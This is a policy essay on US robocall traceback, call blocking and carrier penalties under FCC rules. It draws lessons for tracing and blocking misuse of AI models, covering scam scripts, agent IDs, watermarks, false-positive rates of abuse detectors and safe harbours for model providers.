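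The FCC sends Congress a spreadsheet of providers that refused to take part in traces, but the report itself gives no total. Tom Walker led fraud investigations for AT&T and T-Mobile for 20 years. In earlier quarterly data, he found 49 providers that each received more than five requests between April 2023 and December 2024 and reportedly left at least 85 percent unanswered. Commsrisk's *Top US Expert Slams FCC for ‘Intentionally’ Hiding Robocall Crime Statistics*, which reports his analysis, says that 18 of the 49 were still in good standing with the FCC. The quarterly reports stopped after 2024, so this count would now be harder to repeat.

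Which scam calls get traced depends on what YouMail's users, honeypots, banks and others report, and then on what the ITG's staff consider worth the effort, so the traces are not a random sample. The staff's choices have also changed over time. Bercu said that a few years ago the ITG wasn't specifically tracing targeted live scams. The self-reported foreign share fell from about 50 percent in 2020 to under 10 percent in 2025, but those figures cover different mixtures of calls, so the fall is poor evidence that foreign scammers have gone away.

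### Does tracing come too late?

Traceback begins after someone has received the call, and sometimes after they have lost money. Priezkalns of Commsrisk objects to the claim that better tracing justifies the cost of STIR/SHAKEN, because traced calls have already reached their victims.

A trace can prevent most of the calls in a mass robocall campaign, even if it takes days. The robocaller in Frankel's example places 200,000 calls a day for 20 days, or four million calls. A trace that starts on the first day and takes 60 hours ends after about 500,000 calls. If the originating provider then cuts the caller off, the trace prevents the other 3.5 million, unless the caller finds another provider. This argument is much weaker for a scammer who makes a few well-researched live calls, which are a growing part of the ITG's work.

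A trace can still help people the scammer has called but not yet robbed. In a current pilot with several large banks and carriers, the ITG starts a trace when someone spoofs a bank's number and uses the results to look for other potential victims.

Walker considers traceback the most effective measure against illegal robocalls and blames the FCC for acting on only a tiny share of the results. Priezkalns finds it odd to call a measure effective when it leads to so little. They may be judging it by different outcomes. Most completed traces lead the originating provider to warn or drop its customer, which costs the government nothing, but few lead to a case against the person who made the calls.

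### Jäger: tracing without the wait

Adei and colleagues propose replacing the chain of questions with records that every company deposits in advance. Their system, Jäger (German for "hunter"), encrypts the records so that only someone who already knows about a particular call can look it up. An unencrypted central database of all calls would reveal who phones whom across the whole country, as well as each carrier's trading partners and volumes.

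Two organisations would run it. The Record Store would keep the encrypted records, and the Traceback Authority would approve traces. When Company C carries a call, it does the following:

1. C computes a label for the call with the Authority's help: label = F(k; number shown, number called, time). F is a function whose output looks random, and k is a secret key that only the Authority holds. The cryptography lets C learn the label without learning k, while the Authority learns neither phone number.
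2. C writes down its own name and those of its two neighbours, B and D. It encrypts this so that opening it requires the Authority's signature on the label.
3. C sends the result to the Record Store, filed under a scrambled form of the label. It adds a group signature, which proves that some member company sent the record without showing which one. The Authority can unmask a company that files false records.

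An investigator who has the two numbers and the time from a complaint can then ask the Authority for the matching labels and signatures, fetch the records and decrypt them. The investigator asks for 21 labels, one for each second from ten seconds before the reported time to ten seconds after it, because a call reaches each company at a slightly different moment.

Every record names three companies, so a trace can succeed even if some records are missing. In the Ohio example, B's record alone would show that the call went from A to B to C. If two companies' records conflict, investigators know that at least one is wrong and can question both companies.

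A thief who copied the Record Store's files couldn't read them or check whether two particular people had spoken, provided the Store and the Authority didn't collude. A dishonest carrier could still try to guess phone numbers and times, so both organisations would limit how many requests each carrier can make. A corrupt Authority could also refuse to unmask a carrier that files false records.

Adei and colleagues tested a prototype on simulated calls, because the law protects real call records. They modelled 7,000 carriers and 10,000 calls a second, a volume they admit is arbitrary. Depositing a record took about four milliseconds of computing, and a trace took 0.75 seconds. At that rate, the system could run nearly 3.5 million traces a month, not counting communication delays or any human review. Storage would grow by 1.5 terabytes a day, at a cost of roughly $100 a day.

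They also simulated partial adoption, with all robocalls starting from the smallest 10 percent of carriers. Jäger would trace 27 percent of the robocalls if only the largest 2 percent of carriers used it, and 55 percent if the largest 10 percent did. These results depend on how closely the simulated network resembles the real one.

No carrier or regulator appears to have adopted Jäger. Its designers, Adei and colleagues, say it needs a legal mandate to be effective, and in June 2025 Bercu still described tracing as a "semi-automated" process that goes one company at a time. He and colleagues object that Jäger makes carriers process and upload a record of every call, although investigators will want only a few. They propose that carriers keep their own records and that neighbouring carriers sign them so that nobody can alter them undetected. A central server would get copies only when a carrier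 on the route doesn't cooperate. This would greatly reduce the traffic, but a tracing centre would need an online connection to each carrier's records. Adei and colleagues had rejected such connections because hackers could use them to reach customers' call histories.

Faster tracing would also shift the delay to investigation. Jäger can't be used to determine whether a call was illegal, and agencies that act on few of today's 5,000 traces a year could not investigate millions. Jäger would help most if originating providers cut off the callers it identified without waiting for the government to bring a case.

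### What the victim of an AI-written scam can show

The woman in Ohio has two phone numbers and the time of the call, which together point to one entry in her phone company's records. If a model wrote the voicemail's script, nothing in the recording identifies the model or the account that requested the script, so the trace would lead only to the caller.

In most cases, then, police have to identify the fraudster before they can find the model provider. Once a phone trace has identified the caller, they can look for payments to an AI company and ask that company for the account's history, which may reveal accomplices or other scripts. But this doesn't help when the phone trace fails, which is when investigators most need another lead.

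Investigators could instead ask model providers to search their stored answers for the text of the scam. Jäger suggests limiting the intrusion by having the provider compute a label from each answer, so that only someone with the same text can find the record. But if a fraudster changes even one word of the script, its label will no longer match the stored one. Call tracing avoids this problem because every company on a call's route records the same number called.

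A looser search would also find honest messages. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a provider produces a billion answers a month and one in ten million is a genuine bank's warning that resembles the script. The search would return 100 innocent matches for that month. Investigators also wouldn't know which provider to ask, so they would have to ask all of them. If the fraudster ran an open-weight model on their own computer, no provider would have a record.

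When an account that comes to light belongs to a reseller, the next step is much like a phone trace. The model provider gives the reseller the time and reference number of the request, and the reseller looks up its customer. With the stable customer code proposed in the previous section, this would take a single search. An honest reseller that keeps logs could answer within 24 hours, although no US rule seems to require it to keep logs or answer that quickly. A proxy network built to hide its customers would presumably behave like GUGUcompany.

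### Identifiers for AI agents

An AI agent that places the calls itself leaves more to trace, because it has to deal with a phone company. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes that such agents carry an ID. The ID would identify a particular user's session with an AI system, whereas Web Bot Auth, the signing scheme for agents that visit websites, identifies the operator. It would also contain or link to information such as the company running the system, earlier incidents, and any agent that created the current one.

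In one of their scenarios, a user tells an agent to run a phone scam, and the agent creates several sub-agents, perhaps at different AI companies. Each sub-agent gives its ID to the phone company, which stores it in the call record. When victims complain, the phone company alerts the police. The police use the IDs to find out which AI companies ran the sub-agents, then obtain the companies' logs, with a warrant if necessary. Links between the IDs lead back to the original agent and its user.

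In this scenario the victim's call record leads to the AI company, a link that is missing when the scammer uses a written script. Chan and colleagues claim only a modest gain from an ID, because police could probably follow the agents' internet addresses instead. An ID might save time without enabling an otherwise impossible investigation.

They also point out that a scammer could choose an AI company that doesn't issue IDs or run the agent privately. To counter this, they suggest that phone companies demand an ID before providing service. But a phone company can enforce this only if it knows the customer is an agent, and a scammer can claim to be an ordinary business with dialling software. The rule would be more effective at companies that sell phone service specifically for AI agents, since those companies know their customers are agents.

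IDs would not help trace a script that a person copies from a chat window into a dialling program, because no agent contacts the phone company. A user can also break the link between two agents by manually copying one agent's instructions into a new session. Stolen or forged IDs could lead investigators to innocent people, and Chan and colleagues advise against treating an ID as conclusive evidence.

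### Marks in the output

Another option is to put the identifier into the model's output. A watermark is a pattern hidden in the text, image or sound, while provenance metadata is a signed label attached to the file. Most watermarks show only that AI produced something. Chan and colleagues suggest that either method could also carry an ID, but say it is unclear how well the marks would survive a user's attempts to remove them.

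Phone scams are a hard case for both methods. A call transmits sound, not a file, so the metadata is lost when the scammer plays the recording. A watermark in a cloned voice might survive if its designers had allowed for phone networks' compression, but detecting it would also require a recording of the call, such as a voicemail. A watermark in a written script is lost if the caller puts the script in their own words. Watermarks are therefore more useful for tracing cloned voices than scripts, and only where the maker of the voice software chooses to add them.

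### Sharing reports between AI companies

Phone companies can share what they know about suspect calls partly because the law allows it. The Communications Act lets them disclose customer records to protect against fraudulent, abusive or unlawful use of their services, and FCC rules require them to answer the ITG. But Bercu told Congress that privacy rules still discourage carriers from sharing data that could reveal fraud, and asked for a safe harbour. Rupy supports a bill that would give immunity for receiving, sharing and publishing traceback information.

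AI companies seem to have no equivalent of the ITG and no duty to answer each other's questions, but they do have some voluntary arrangements. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes the leading American developers, agreed in 2025 to exchange information about threats and vulnerabilities. Anthropic said in its account of the copying campaigns that it was sharing technical indicators with other AI companies, cloud providers and the authorities. It also joined the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT) in 2025, according to GIFCT's *Our Impact in 2025* (2026), but GIFCT deals with terrorism and violent extremism, not fraud.

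The legal basis for sharing information is strongest for hacking. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects American companies that exchange technical signs of an attack, but Congress gave it an expiry date. Security Boulevard's *Trade Groups Urge Faster Federal Action to Address AI-Driven Cyber Risks* (2026) reports that in May 2026 trade groups were pressing to renew frameworks for sharing such information between government and industry. An AI company could probably use such a law to share the web domains in a phishing campaign. It is much less clear that the law would cover sharing information about a customer who had requested a suspicious number of polite messages written as if from banks.

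Sharing information about closed accounts between AI providers would do more to stop repeat abuse than to trace a particular scam. If one provider closes an account for fraud and passes on the payment details, another can refuse the same person. A trace requires a company to search its records in response to an outside request. Because there are only a few leading model providers, a central desk could send each request to all of them at once, which would be quicker than going through five phone companies in turn. But each provider would then receive details of an investigation that, in most cases, had nothing to do with its customers.

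### What companies would have to keep

All these methods except marking the output depend on logs, which put privacy at risk. Even the call records that phone companies already keep for billing can reveal sensitive information. *Secure and Efficient Out-of-band Call Metadata Transmission* cites research in which call metadata alone exposed a person with multiple sclerosis, a woman seeking an abortion and someone who often phoned a gun dealer. A model provider's logs can reveal more because they can include what users wrote.

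AI logs would also have to be kept longer to be equally useful. A phone company creates its record when the scam call happens, so if the victim complains the next day, the record is one day old. A fraudster may get a script from a model in January and still be using it in June. If the provider deletes conversations after 30 days, the evidence will be gone by the time a victim in June complains.

IDs would add to the data companies store. Chan and colleagues warn that outsiders could use a long-lived ID to track a user across services, much as websites do with cookies, and that a government could force an AI company to reveal who is behind an ID. They recommend limited trials in areas where agents can do serious damage, such as large payments and contact with people, and would still let agents without IDs use services.

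A model provider could limit the loss of privacy by keeping different records for different periods. It might keep account details, payment data and the times of requests for a year, delete most customers' text within weeks, and retain the text from accounts it has closed for abuse. The police would need a warrant to read any of the text. This would preserve evidence against fraudsters the provider had caught, but investigators looking into those it never noticed would find the account records and request times without the text of the scam script.

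## Who decides what to block, and what if they are wrong?

A trace usually ends after the victim has answered the call. Blocking can stop the call before it rings, but the phone company has to decide almost at once, usually without knowing who is calling or why. A wrong decision either lets a scam through or stops a legitimate call, such as one from a pharmacy to a patient. Until 2017, US regulators worried mainly about stopping legitimate calls and generally treated call blocking as unlawful.

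### From a duty to connect calls to a duty to block them

The FCC's call completion rules required phone companies to deliver calls, and the agency allowed blocking only in "rare and limited circumstances", according to the Federal Register (2018). In 2016 an industry group, the Robocall Strike Force, asked when a carrier could block a call it believed to be illegal. FCC staff began with the easiest case, numbers that are used only to receive calls. The IRS, the US tax agency, has such numbers, and any call that displays one of them is a fake. Carriers could block these calls if the number's owner asked them to.

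In November 2017 the FCC wrote this into its rules. It also let carriers block numbers that can't exist (such as 000-000-0000), numbers that no phone company has received, and numbers that a company holds but hasn't given to a customer. Nobody has a lawful reason to display any of these. A list of numbers that should never place calls is called a do-not-originate list.

ZipDX objected that robocallers would choose other numbers. The FCC replied that blocking the IRS's numbers would still help, because they are among the most likely to lure people into scams. Both were probably right. A scammer who can't display the IRS's number can make just as many calls, but those calls will be less convincing.

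In June 2019 the FCC went further and let carriers block unwanted calls by default using "reasonable analytics", software that looks for suspicious patterns in traffic, as long as customers could opt out. The agency chose not to prescribe the criteria because rigid rules could help callers evade the blocking and keep carriers from adapting to new tactics (Federal Register, 2019).

Carriers were first allowed to use do-not-originate lists and are now required to. The requirement initially covered only gateway providers, but the FCC's *Advanced Methods to Target and Eliminate Unlawful Robocalls* (2025) extended it to every US company that handles a call, effective December 15, 2025. The FCC's *Ninth Further Notice of Proposed Rulemaking in CG Docket No. 17-59* (2025) then proposed deleting the old permission as obsolete. However, the agency has declined to require carriers to block calls based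 on analytics. Carriers must therefore block calls when a mistake is unlikely, but they can decide for themselves when blocking requires judgement.

Even the lists leave carriers some choice, because each may use its own. Somos, a company that manages phone-number data, told the FCC that about 70 percent of possible ten-digit numbers belong to no carrier and should never appear on a call. The FCC still didn't require carriers to list them all. Some older equipment can hold only a limited list, and carriers already have to troubleshoot some public-safety calls to get them through. Most calls cross several networks, so a carrier with a longer list can block calls that another carrier's list misses.

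### Analytics, labels and the safe harbour

Analytics software looks for suspicious patterns, such as a burst of calls from one number, the same number calling from several places, or many calls that never connect. According to the Congressional Research Service, carriers use these patterns voluntarily, and a match normally leads to more analysis or a "spam likely" label, not an immediate block. A labelled call still rings, but the label warns the recipient not to trust it.

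Many carriers buy this software from specialists such as Hiya, First Orion and TNS, so the company that judges a call may be one the caller has never dealt with. Before AT&T blocks a number across its whole network, its investigators look into each suspicious pattern and call the number themselves, according to an FCC staff report quoted in Commsrisk's *Plenty of Call Blocking Apps, but Few Inter-Telco Calls Authenticated by STIR/SHAKEN*.

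A carrier that blocked a lawful call by mistake could still have broken its duty to connect calls. The FCC's *Advanced Methods To Target and Eliminate Unlawful Robocalls* (2020) removed that risk with a safe harbour for carriers that block unwanted calls by reasonable analytics. The FCC accepted that some legal calls would be lost and judged the benefits to be greater. (It also protected carriers that refuse all traffic from certain providers, a penalty covered in the next section.)

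To qualify for the protection, a carrier must use analytics that take account of call signatures where they exist and treat competitors evenly. It must also let customers opt out and can't charge them a separate fee. In December 2020 the FCC extended the safe harbour to blocking without an opt-out, if the calls fit a pattern that is "highly likely to be illegal" (Federal Register, 2021). The eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations, requires a carrier using this version to have human oversight and to stop blocking as soon as it knows that the calls are probably lawful.

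| Ground for action | Must carriers do it? | Can the person called opt out? | Does the caller get an automatic notice? | Free way for the caller to dispute it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number on a do-not-originate list | Yes | No | Not required | Yes |
| Analytics: probably unwanted | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Analytics: highly likely to be illegal | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Spam label only | No | Depends on the carrier | Not required | Not required |

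The last row matters to lawful callers because a label can lose them nearly as many answered calls as a block. The December 2020 order, which the debt collectors' trade body ACA International (2021) republished, sets no redress requirements for labels.

### How often do carriers block the wrong calls?

Blocking companies and callers gave the FCC error rates that differed by a factor of about a hundred. TNS said that 0.2 percent of the calls it rated were false positives, meaning wanted calls it had marked as bad. Nomorobo, which blocks calls for several carriers, reported a rate of 0.21 percent for landlines in January 2020 and lower rates in 2019. ACA International cited a survey in which carriers blocked 21 percent of lawful calls.

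Part of the gap comes from what each side divides by. TransNexus' *FCC issues staff report on robocall blocking tools* describes the companies' estimates as a share of all the calls they analysed. JD Supra, a legal news site, treats them as a share of blocked calls, and points out that even a rate below 1 percent would mean millions of mistakes. Suppose a company analyses 100 million calls and blocks 5 million. An error rate of 0.2 percent means 200,000 wrongly blocked calls (4 percent of the blocks) if it is a share of analysed calls, but 10,000 if it is a share of blocked calls.

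Callers care about the share of their own calls that fail. If those 200,000 mistakes all affected a few debt collectors and pharmacies that placed a million calls between them, those callers would lose 20 percent of their calls, and both sides' figures could be accurate.

TNS based its rate on customer feedback, but people seldom complain about a call they never knew they missed. ACA International counted lawful calls, including some that customers may not have wanted. For example, a debtor may have chosen a setting that blocks collectors. According to Mintz (2021), the FCC's follow-up report in 2021 again noted that companies report few false positives, so the evidence still comes largely from the companies themselves.

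A lawful caller can lose many of its calls to mistaken blocking. One member of ACA International said that about 39 percent of its outbound calls failed in autumn 2019, including 97,006 in a single week (ACA International 2020). A credit union counted more than 100,000 blocked calls over about three months. Its trade association suggested that credit unions' fraud warnings may be blocked because, like some scams, they are short calls made in high volume from a toll-free number.

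Verdicts also change often. A study cited by ACA International found that 12.6 percent of numbers changed their labelled or blocked status each month. Some of those numbers may have changed hands or been used differently, but a business whose number is newly labelled or blocked can't easily tell what it did wrong.

### Getting a number unblocked

Before the FCC set rules for redress, some callers had to pay for it. One caller told the agency that Nomorobo took error reports only from paying customers, and another company's blocking service asked for $500 a month to remove labels and blocks. Since 2020, free redress has been a condition of the safe harbour. A carrier must publish a contact point and promptly unblock any number it finds it has blocked wrongly. In disputes about call signatures, the carrier must also give a status update within 24 hours.

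A caller has to know which company blocked the call before it can complain. TCN, which sells calling software to businesses, said it spent 10 to 20 hours diagnosing each wrong block and reporting it to the right company. The FCC's 2025 order addresses this with a standard message that reads "Network Blocked" and includes contact details for disputing the block. Carriers had until March 2026 to adopt it. Call recipients can ask for a list of the calls their carrier's optional analytics blocked in the past 28 days.

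The FCC rejected the idea of a list of critical numbers that carriers would never block. It feared the list would do more harm than good, because a scammer who spoofed a listed number would get through everywhere. Instead, it told carriers to make all reasonable efforts to let calls from emergency services through.

### Why most alarms about rare abuse are false

Callers' complaints matter partly because better software can't remove nearly all mistakes. When abuse is rare, even a very good detector flags mostly honest people, as the warning signs for new customers do.

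Suppose a model provider receives one million requests, of which 1,000 are abusive. Its detector catches 95 percent of the abusive ones and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest.

| | Requests | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Abusive | 1,000 | 950 |
| Lawful | 999,000 | 9,990 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,940 |

Only 950 of the 10,940 flags (8.7 percent) are correct, because good requests outnumber bad ones by 999 to one. The same detector looks excellent when tested on equal numbers of each. For half its flags to be correct, the provider would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 1 percent to less than 0.1 percent without missing any more abuse.

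The same detector would be right much more often when it flagged a phone call, if bad calls are as common as they seem. TNS tags 10 to 12 percent of the calls that pass a signature check as unwanted. If one call in ten is bad, a million calls would produce 95,000 correct flags and 9,000 false ones, so 91 percent of the flags would be right. A model provider that copied a carrier's blocking policy could therefore make far more mistakes than the carrier for each abuser it stopped, even if its detector were just as accurate.

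Whether to block automatically depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. In the example, the provider refuses about 10.5 lawful requests for every abusive one. If a wrong refusal costs an honest customer $1 in lost time, automatic refusal prevents more harm than it causes when the average abusive request would do more than $10.50 of harm. A scam script could easily do that. If the provider instead closes the account, and an honest business loses $10,000, the average harm prevented would have to exceed $105,000.

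This favours automatic refusal of single requests and human review before a ban. It also favours automatic blocking of requests where one success could be catastrophic, such as those for help with a biological weapon, even if nearly every flag is false. But reviewing the 10,940 flags per million requests would take about 365 hours at two minutes each, and the reviewers would read thousands of lawful customers' messages.

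### What model providers do now

Model providers use both automatic checks and investigation. In its account of the copying campaigns, Anthropic says it has built several classifiers, which sort requests by how suspicious they look, as well as tools that recognise a campaign by its behaviour and tools that look for coordination across many accounts. The company bans the accounts it identifies. It is also working on ways to make Claude's answers less useful for training a copy without making them worse for ordinary customers. If this did make an honest customer's answers worse, it would harm them much less than a mistaken ban.

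Looking at whole accounts partly solves the base-rate problem. With the detector above, an honest customer who sends 100 requests gets one false flag on average, while someone who sends 100 abusive requests gets 95. If the provider investigates only customers with at least ten flags, the honest one has less than a one in ten million chance of being investigated.

That figure holds only if the detector's mistakes are independent, and often they won't be. A bank that uses a model to write fraud warnings sends similar requests all day, and a detector that wrongly flags one will probably flag the rest. The bank might collect 100 flags as quickly as a scammer would. Someone has to ask the bank what it is doing before closing its account, as AT&T's investigators do when they call a suspicious number. Account-level analysis also misses the fraudster who needs only one script.

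OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all publish reports on misuse they have found. The figures, such as the 24,000 accounts Anthropic found in the copying campaigns, count only what the company caught. In the example above, the provider could truthfully report 950 abusive requests, but a worse detector might also catch 950 out of 100,000. A rise from one year to the next could mean more abuse, better detection or a decision to publish more.

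The timing of detection is also hard to judge from such reports. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, and says this gave it "unprecedented visibility" into how such an operation develops. The word "unprecedented" suggests that Anthropic had usually learned of earlier campaigns at a later stage.

Measuring what a detector misses is difficult because so little of the unflagged traffic is abusive. In the example, 50 of the 989,060 unflagged requests are abusive, about one in 20,000, so reviewers would have to read about 200,000 requests to find ten. An outside tester could instead send a known set of abusive requests through test accounts and count how many the provider stops. This would give a catch rate, which the threat reports don't, but only for the kinds of abuse the tester thought of.

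Customers who lose their accounts are in a weaker position than blocked callers. OpenAI and Anthropic accept appeals, but no US rule like the FCC's seems to require a model provider to explain a ban, name a contact or reply by a deadline. A blocked caller can often reach the same person through another number or by post, but a small company that has built its product on one model may have to rewrite that product before it can serve its customers again.

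### What content adds to patterns

Carriers judge calls almost entirely by pattern. That failed for the credit union's warnings, which anyone listening would probably have recognized as harmless. By contrast, only the pattern revealed that the data-analyst prompt was part of the copying campaigns. A provider that can compare content with patterns should make fewer mistakes than one that has only one of the two.

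Content helps least when lawful and harmful work need the same words, as with the fake Coinbase script. A security engineer looking for flaws in a company's software may ask the same question as someone who wants to steal the company's data, and a novelist's con artist talks like a real one. Better screening software won't reveal the customer's purpose in these cases, so the provider has to learn it from other sources, such as the customer's history or the identity checks discussed earlier.

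Compute providers, which see usage but normally not prompts, have even less evidence than carriers. They can act when someone else reports a customer or when the customer doesn't pay its bill. They should also be slower to act on a suspicion, because a company may run its website, payroll and customer records on their servers, and cutting it off by mistake would do far more damage than refusing one prompt.

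### Contracts under which the provider keeps nothing

Some businesses, such as hospitals and law firms, don't want a model provider to store their prompts. Providers including OpenAI and Anthropic offer certain customers contracts under which they don't keep the text once the model has answered. The provider can still run a classifier on each request as it arrives, because the model has to process the text anyway. But when a new kind of abuse comes to light, the provider can't search past requests for earlier examples.

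Deleting the text also makes mistakes harder to correct. If a classifier flags a hospital's question about a dangerous drug and nobody keeps the question, a reviewer can't check whether the flag was right. The hospital can supply its own copy, but the reviewer can't be sure the copy is accurate, because an abuser could supply an altered one.

A provider could keep the time and type of each flag but not the text. It could then count flags by account, but it couldn't tell a scammer from a bank whose warnings look like scams. Or the contract could let the provider store flagged exchanges, and no others, for a short time. In the base-rate example, it would store about 1 percent of the traffic, but more than nine in ten of the stored exchanges would belong to lawful customers. A law firm might object to having even one of its exchanges stored.

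A customer that insists on no storage could instead keep its own logs, name someone to answer the provider's questions within a day, and agree that the provider may suspend the service if nobody answers. This arrangement is reasonable for a hospital the provider has checked carefully, but it would be a poor one for a reseller, because the reseller's unknown customers are the people the provider most needs to examine.

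### Should AI providers have a safe harbour too?

A safe harbour would protect model providers that block lawful customers in good faith. The FCC argued for protecting carriers on the grounds that they are in the best position to detect bad calls, and that fear of liability should not keep them from using their tools. Model providers are also well placed to detect abuse, and a business that loses its account may sue them.

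Carriers, however, needed protection because the law obliged them to connect calls, whereas model providers have no general duty to serve anyone and their terms usually let them refuse requests and close accounts. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act also shields online services that restrict objectionable material in good faith, although how far this covers an AI company refusing a customer is unsettled. A safe harbour copied from the phone rules might therefore protect model providers from a risk they hardly face. The FCC refused a safe harbour for do-not-originate blocking on similar grounds, since it knew of no carrier that had faced liability for such blocking.

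Lawful callers also objected when the FCC considered wider protection for carriers. According to TransNexus' *Comments filed on FCC robocalling fourth FNPRM*, they wanted companies to first show that their analytics work, tell callers at once about a block, and correct errors promptly. They also wanted to stop carriers from selling callers a guarantee against blocks and labels. Such sales would have let carriers profit from their own mistakes. Federal Trade Commission staff supported call blocking but urged providers to take steps to avoid blocking wanted calls, according to the Benton Institute's *FTC Provides Comment to FCC Encouraging Providers of Call-Blocking Services*.

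Those demands point to the best argument for an AI safe harbour, which is that a government could attach conditions to it. Model providers now have few outside obligations to the people they block. In return for legal certainty, they could agree to tell customers about bans, have a person review appeals within a few days, and publish how many bans they reverse. Notices would need an exception where an explanation would help an abuser or expose an investigation. If providers gain little from the protection, few will accept the conditions, and a government that wants customers to have these rights would have to require them directly.

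The opt-out in the original phone safe harbour has no counterpart in AI API enforcement. It protects the carrier's own customer, who can choose to risk more scam calls to miss fewer real ones. The person an AI scam script would harm isn't the model provider's customer and has no setting to adjust. The later safe harbour, for calls that are highly likely to be illegal, is a better precedent because it replaces the customer's choice with human oversight and a duty to stop blocking when the evidence changes.

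Any such law should also keep the requirement that carriers treat competitors evenly. A model provider that blocks copying protects its own business as well as the public. A rival that tests Claude or GPT on thousands of questions for an honest comparison might look like a copier, and it is hard to prove bad faith when the company deciding whom to block gains from the decision.

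## Which penalties changed what carriers do?

Blocking a scam call does not penalize the company that put it on the network. That company can send another, and probably will if the traffic still pays. US authorities have tried to deter these companies with fines, lawsuits and exclusion from the network, and are now considering public ratings and bonds.

The robocall statutes of 1991 and 2009 apply mainly to callers, such as Steve Kramer. But many callers live abroad or use false names, and those investigators find often have no money. Carriers are easier to reach because they keep billing records and depend on other carriers that can refuse their traffic.

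The FCC moved responsibility onto carriers in stages. In 2021 it opened the Robocall Mitigation Database (RMD) and required originating and terminating providers to register. It added gateway providers in 2022 and the remaining intermediate providers in 2023. Since February 2024, every filing has had to include a promise to answer traceback requests on time. A carrier can now break the rules by submitting an incomplete filing or ignoring a traceback request, and either is much easier to prove than complicity in fraud.

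### Fines

The FCC can announce a fine but can't collect it. If a company doesn't pay, the agency refers the case to the Justice Department, which has five years to sue. According to the Congressional Research Service, neither agency collected any of the 2023 penalties that year. Of the nine cases the FCC referred between January 2018 and November 2023, the department actively pursued two. It often can't find the people who owe the money, or it gives other cases priority.

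The FCC told Congress that nobody collected any robocall or spoofing penalties in 2024. The Congressional Research Service says the department "recovered" $9.9 million that year from an Idaho resident who had made thousands of spoofed calls, but given the FCC's statement, this probably means that the department won a judgment, not that it received the money. In another case that year, a company accused of facilitating billions of illegal robocalls agreed to a $10 million penalty but didn't have to pay it because it couldn't afford to.

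On June 4, 2026, the Supreme Court made it easier for companies to refuse to pay FCC fines. The case, *FCC v. AT&T*, concerned customers' location data rather than robocalls. The FCC had fined four mobile carriers for how they handled that data, including $57 million for AT&T. The carriers argued that the agency had denied them the jury trial that the Seventh Amendment guarantees in many civil cases. The Court disagreed by eight votes to one, because an FCC forfeiture order doesn't oblige anyone to pay. A company can wait for the Justice Department to sue, and the trial then considers both the facts and the law from scratch.

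The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) explains that a fined company faces few legal consequences for waiting to pay. No interest builds up, and the FCC can't hold the unpaid fine against the company in its other proceedings. More carriers may now decline to pay. Few had done so before, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Supreme Court Upholds FCC Forfeiture Regime, Clarifying Limits of Jarkesy*, partly because the FCC had maintained that it could enforce its fines without a jury. The law firm still considers the ruling a victory for the agency, since a long investigation and a public finding of liability can push a company to settle. That pressure works on AT&T but is much weaker against an unknown two-person company.

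These collection rates supply a value for q in the screening condition, the share of a penalty that the government collects. In the earlier example, screening cost the provider $1 million a year, and it faced a one-in-five chance of a $10 million fine. The government would have to collect at least this share of the fine for screening to pay:

q = $1 million ÷ (1/5 × $10 million) = 0.5

The record suggests a much lower figure. If the Justice Department pursues two of every nine referrals, wins every case and collects every dollar, q is 0.22 and the expected penalty is about $444,000 a year. If it wins 90% of those cases and the losers can pay only a tenth of what they owe, q falls to 0.02 and the expected penalty to $40,000. Nine referrals are a small sample, and they leave out companies that settle and pay without a referral. Those companies tend to have assets and a reputation to protect,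 so q is higher for them.

Lingo is the clearest case of a carrier changing after the FCC proposed a fine, although the grading rules in its settlement probably mattered more than the money. If the FCC imposes the fine it proposed for Telnyx, the company can now wait for a jury trial. It is unknown whether other carriers began screening because they saw a competitor fined, and the much-cited fall in robocalls in 2022 can't settle the question.

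A fine against a company also does little to an owner who is willing to let it fail, because the owner can leave the debt behind and register a new company.

### Lawsuits against those who help

The Federal Trade Commission enforces the Telemarketing Sales Rule, and states can sue under it too. Besides telemarketers themselves, the rule makes a company liable if it gives "substantial assistance" to a telemarketer while it knows, or "consciously avoids knowing", that the telemarketer is breaking the rule. The $10 million penalty that went unpaid came from a substantial-assistance case against the internet-phone company XCast Labs.

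The knowledge requirement protects a carrier that unwittingly passes on one scam call among millions. It also makes tracebacks more valuable, because a carrier that receives a request learns that someone suspects its traffic. After one request, a carrier can plausibly say that it dealt with the problem, but that is much harder to believe after 329 notifications, the number Avid Telecom received according to the states suing it.

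The attorneys general of nearly every state brought that case in May 2023, in a federal court in Arizona. They sued Avid's owner and a vice-president as well as the company, so any court order against those two people would still apply if they opened another company. More than three years later, the case appears not to have produced a judgment. The claims against Avid remain allegations, and it's too early to tell from this case whether a lawsuit of this size changes what carriers do.

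In August 2025, 51 attorneys general tried something quicker. They sent warning letters to 37 providers, demanding that they stop illegal robocalls from crossing their networks. The attorneys general said these providers had broken FCC rules on tracebacks, registration or mitigation plans. The FCC had removed seven of the 37 from its database (FCC, 2025), so if those seven stopped sending scam calls, it would be hard to attribute the change to the letters. A fair test would compare how often later tracebacks led to the other 30 and to similar companies that received no letter.

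The one certain effect of a warning letter is that its recipient can no longer plausibly claim ignorance in a later lawsuit. But a company that opens under a new name starts with a clean record, so the states would have to show that the same people run it.

### How the FCC removes a carrier from the network

The RMD now holds more than 11,000 filings. In its filing, a provider identifies itself and its owners, says whether it signs calls, and describes how it keeps illegal calls off its network. When the FCC removes a filing, every carrier that connects directly to that company must refuse its calls, apart from emergency calls, or risk a fine like the one the FCC proposed for Voxbeam.

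Removal avoids the weaknesses of fines. The FCC doesn't need the Justice Department, a jury or a solvent defendant, because other carriers enforce the decision. The FCC's *Improving the Effectiveness of the Robocall Mitigation Database* (2026), a set of draft rules from July, describes three procedures for removal.

| Procedure | Main use | Warning to the provider | When neighbours must refuse its calls |
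|---|---|---|---|
| Three-step removal | Most faulty filings | A notice, then an order that allows 14 days to respond | Two business days after removal |
| Two-step removal | Wilful violations, such as a filing without a real mitigation plan | One notice that allows 10 days to respond | Two business days after removal |
| Blocking order | Failure to deal with suspected illegal calls | A notice that allows at least 14 days, then an initial determination that allows at least 14 more | 30 days after the final determination |

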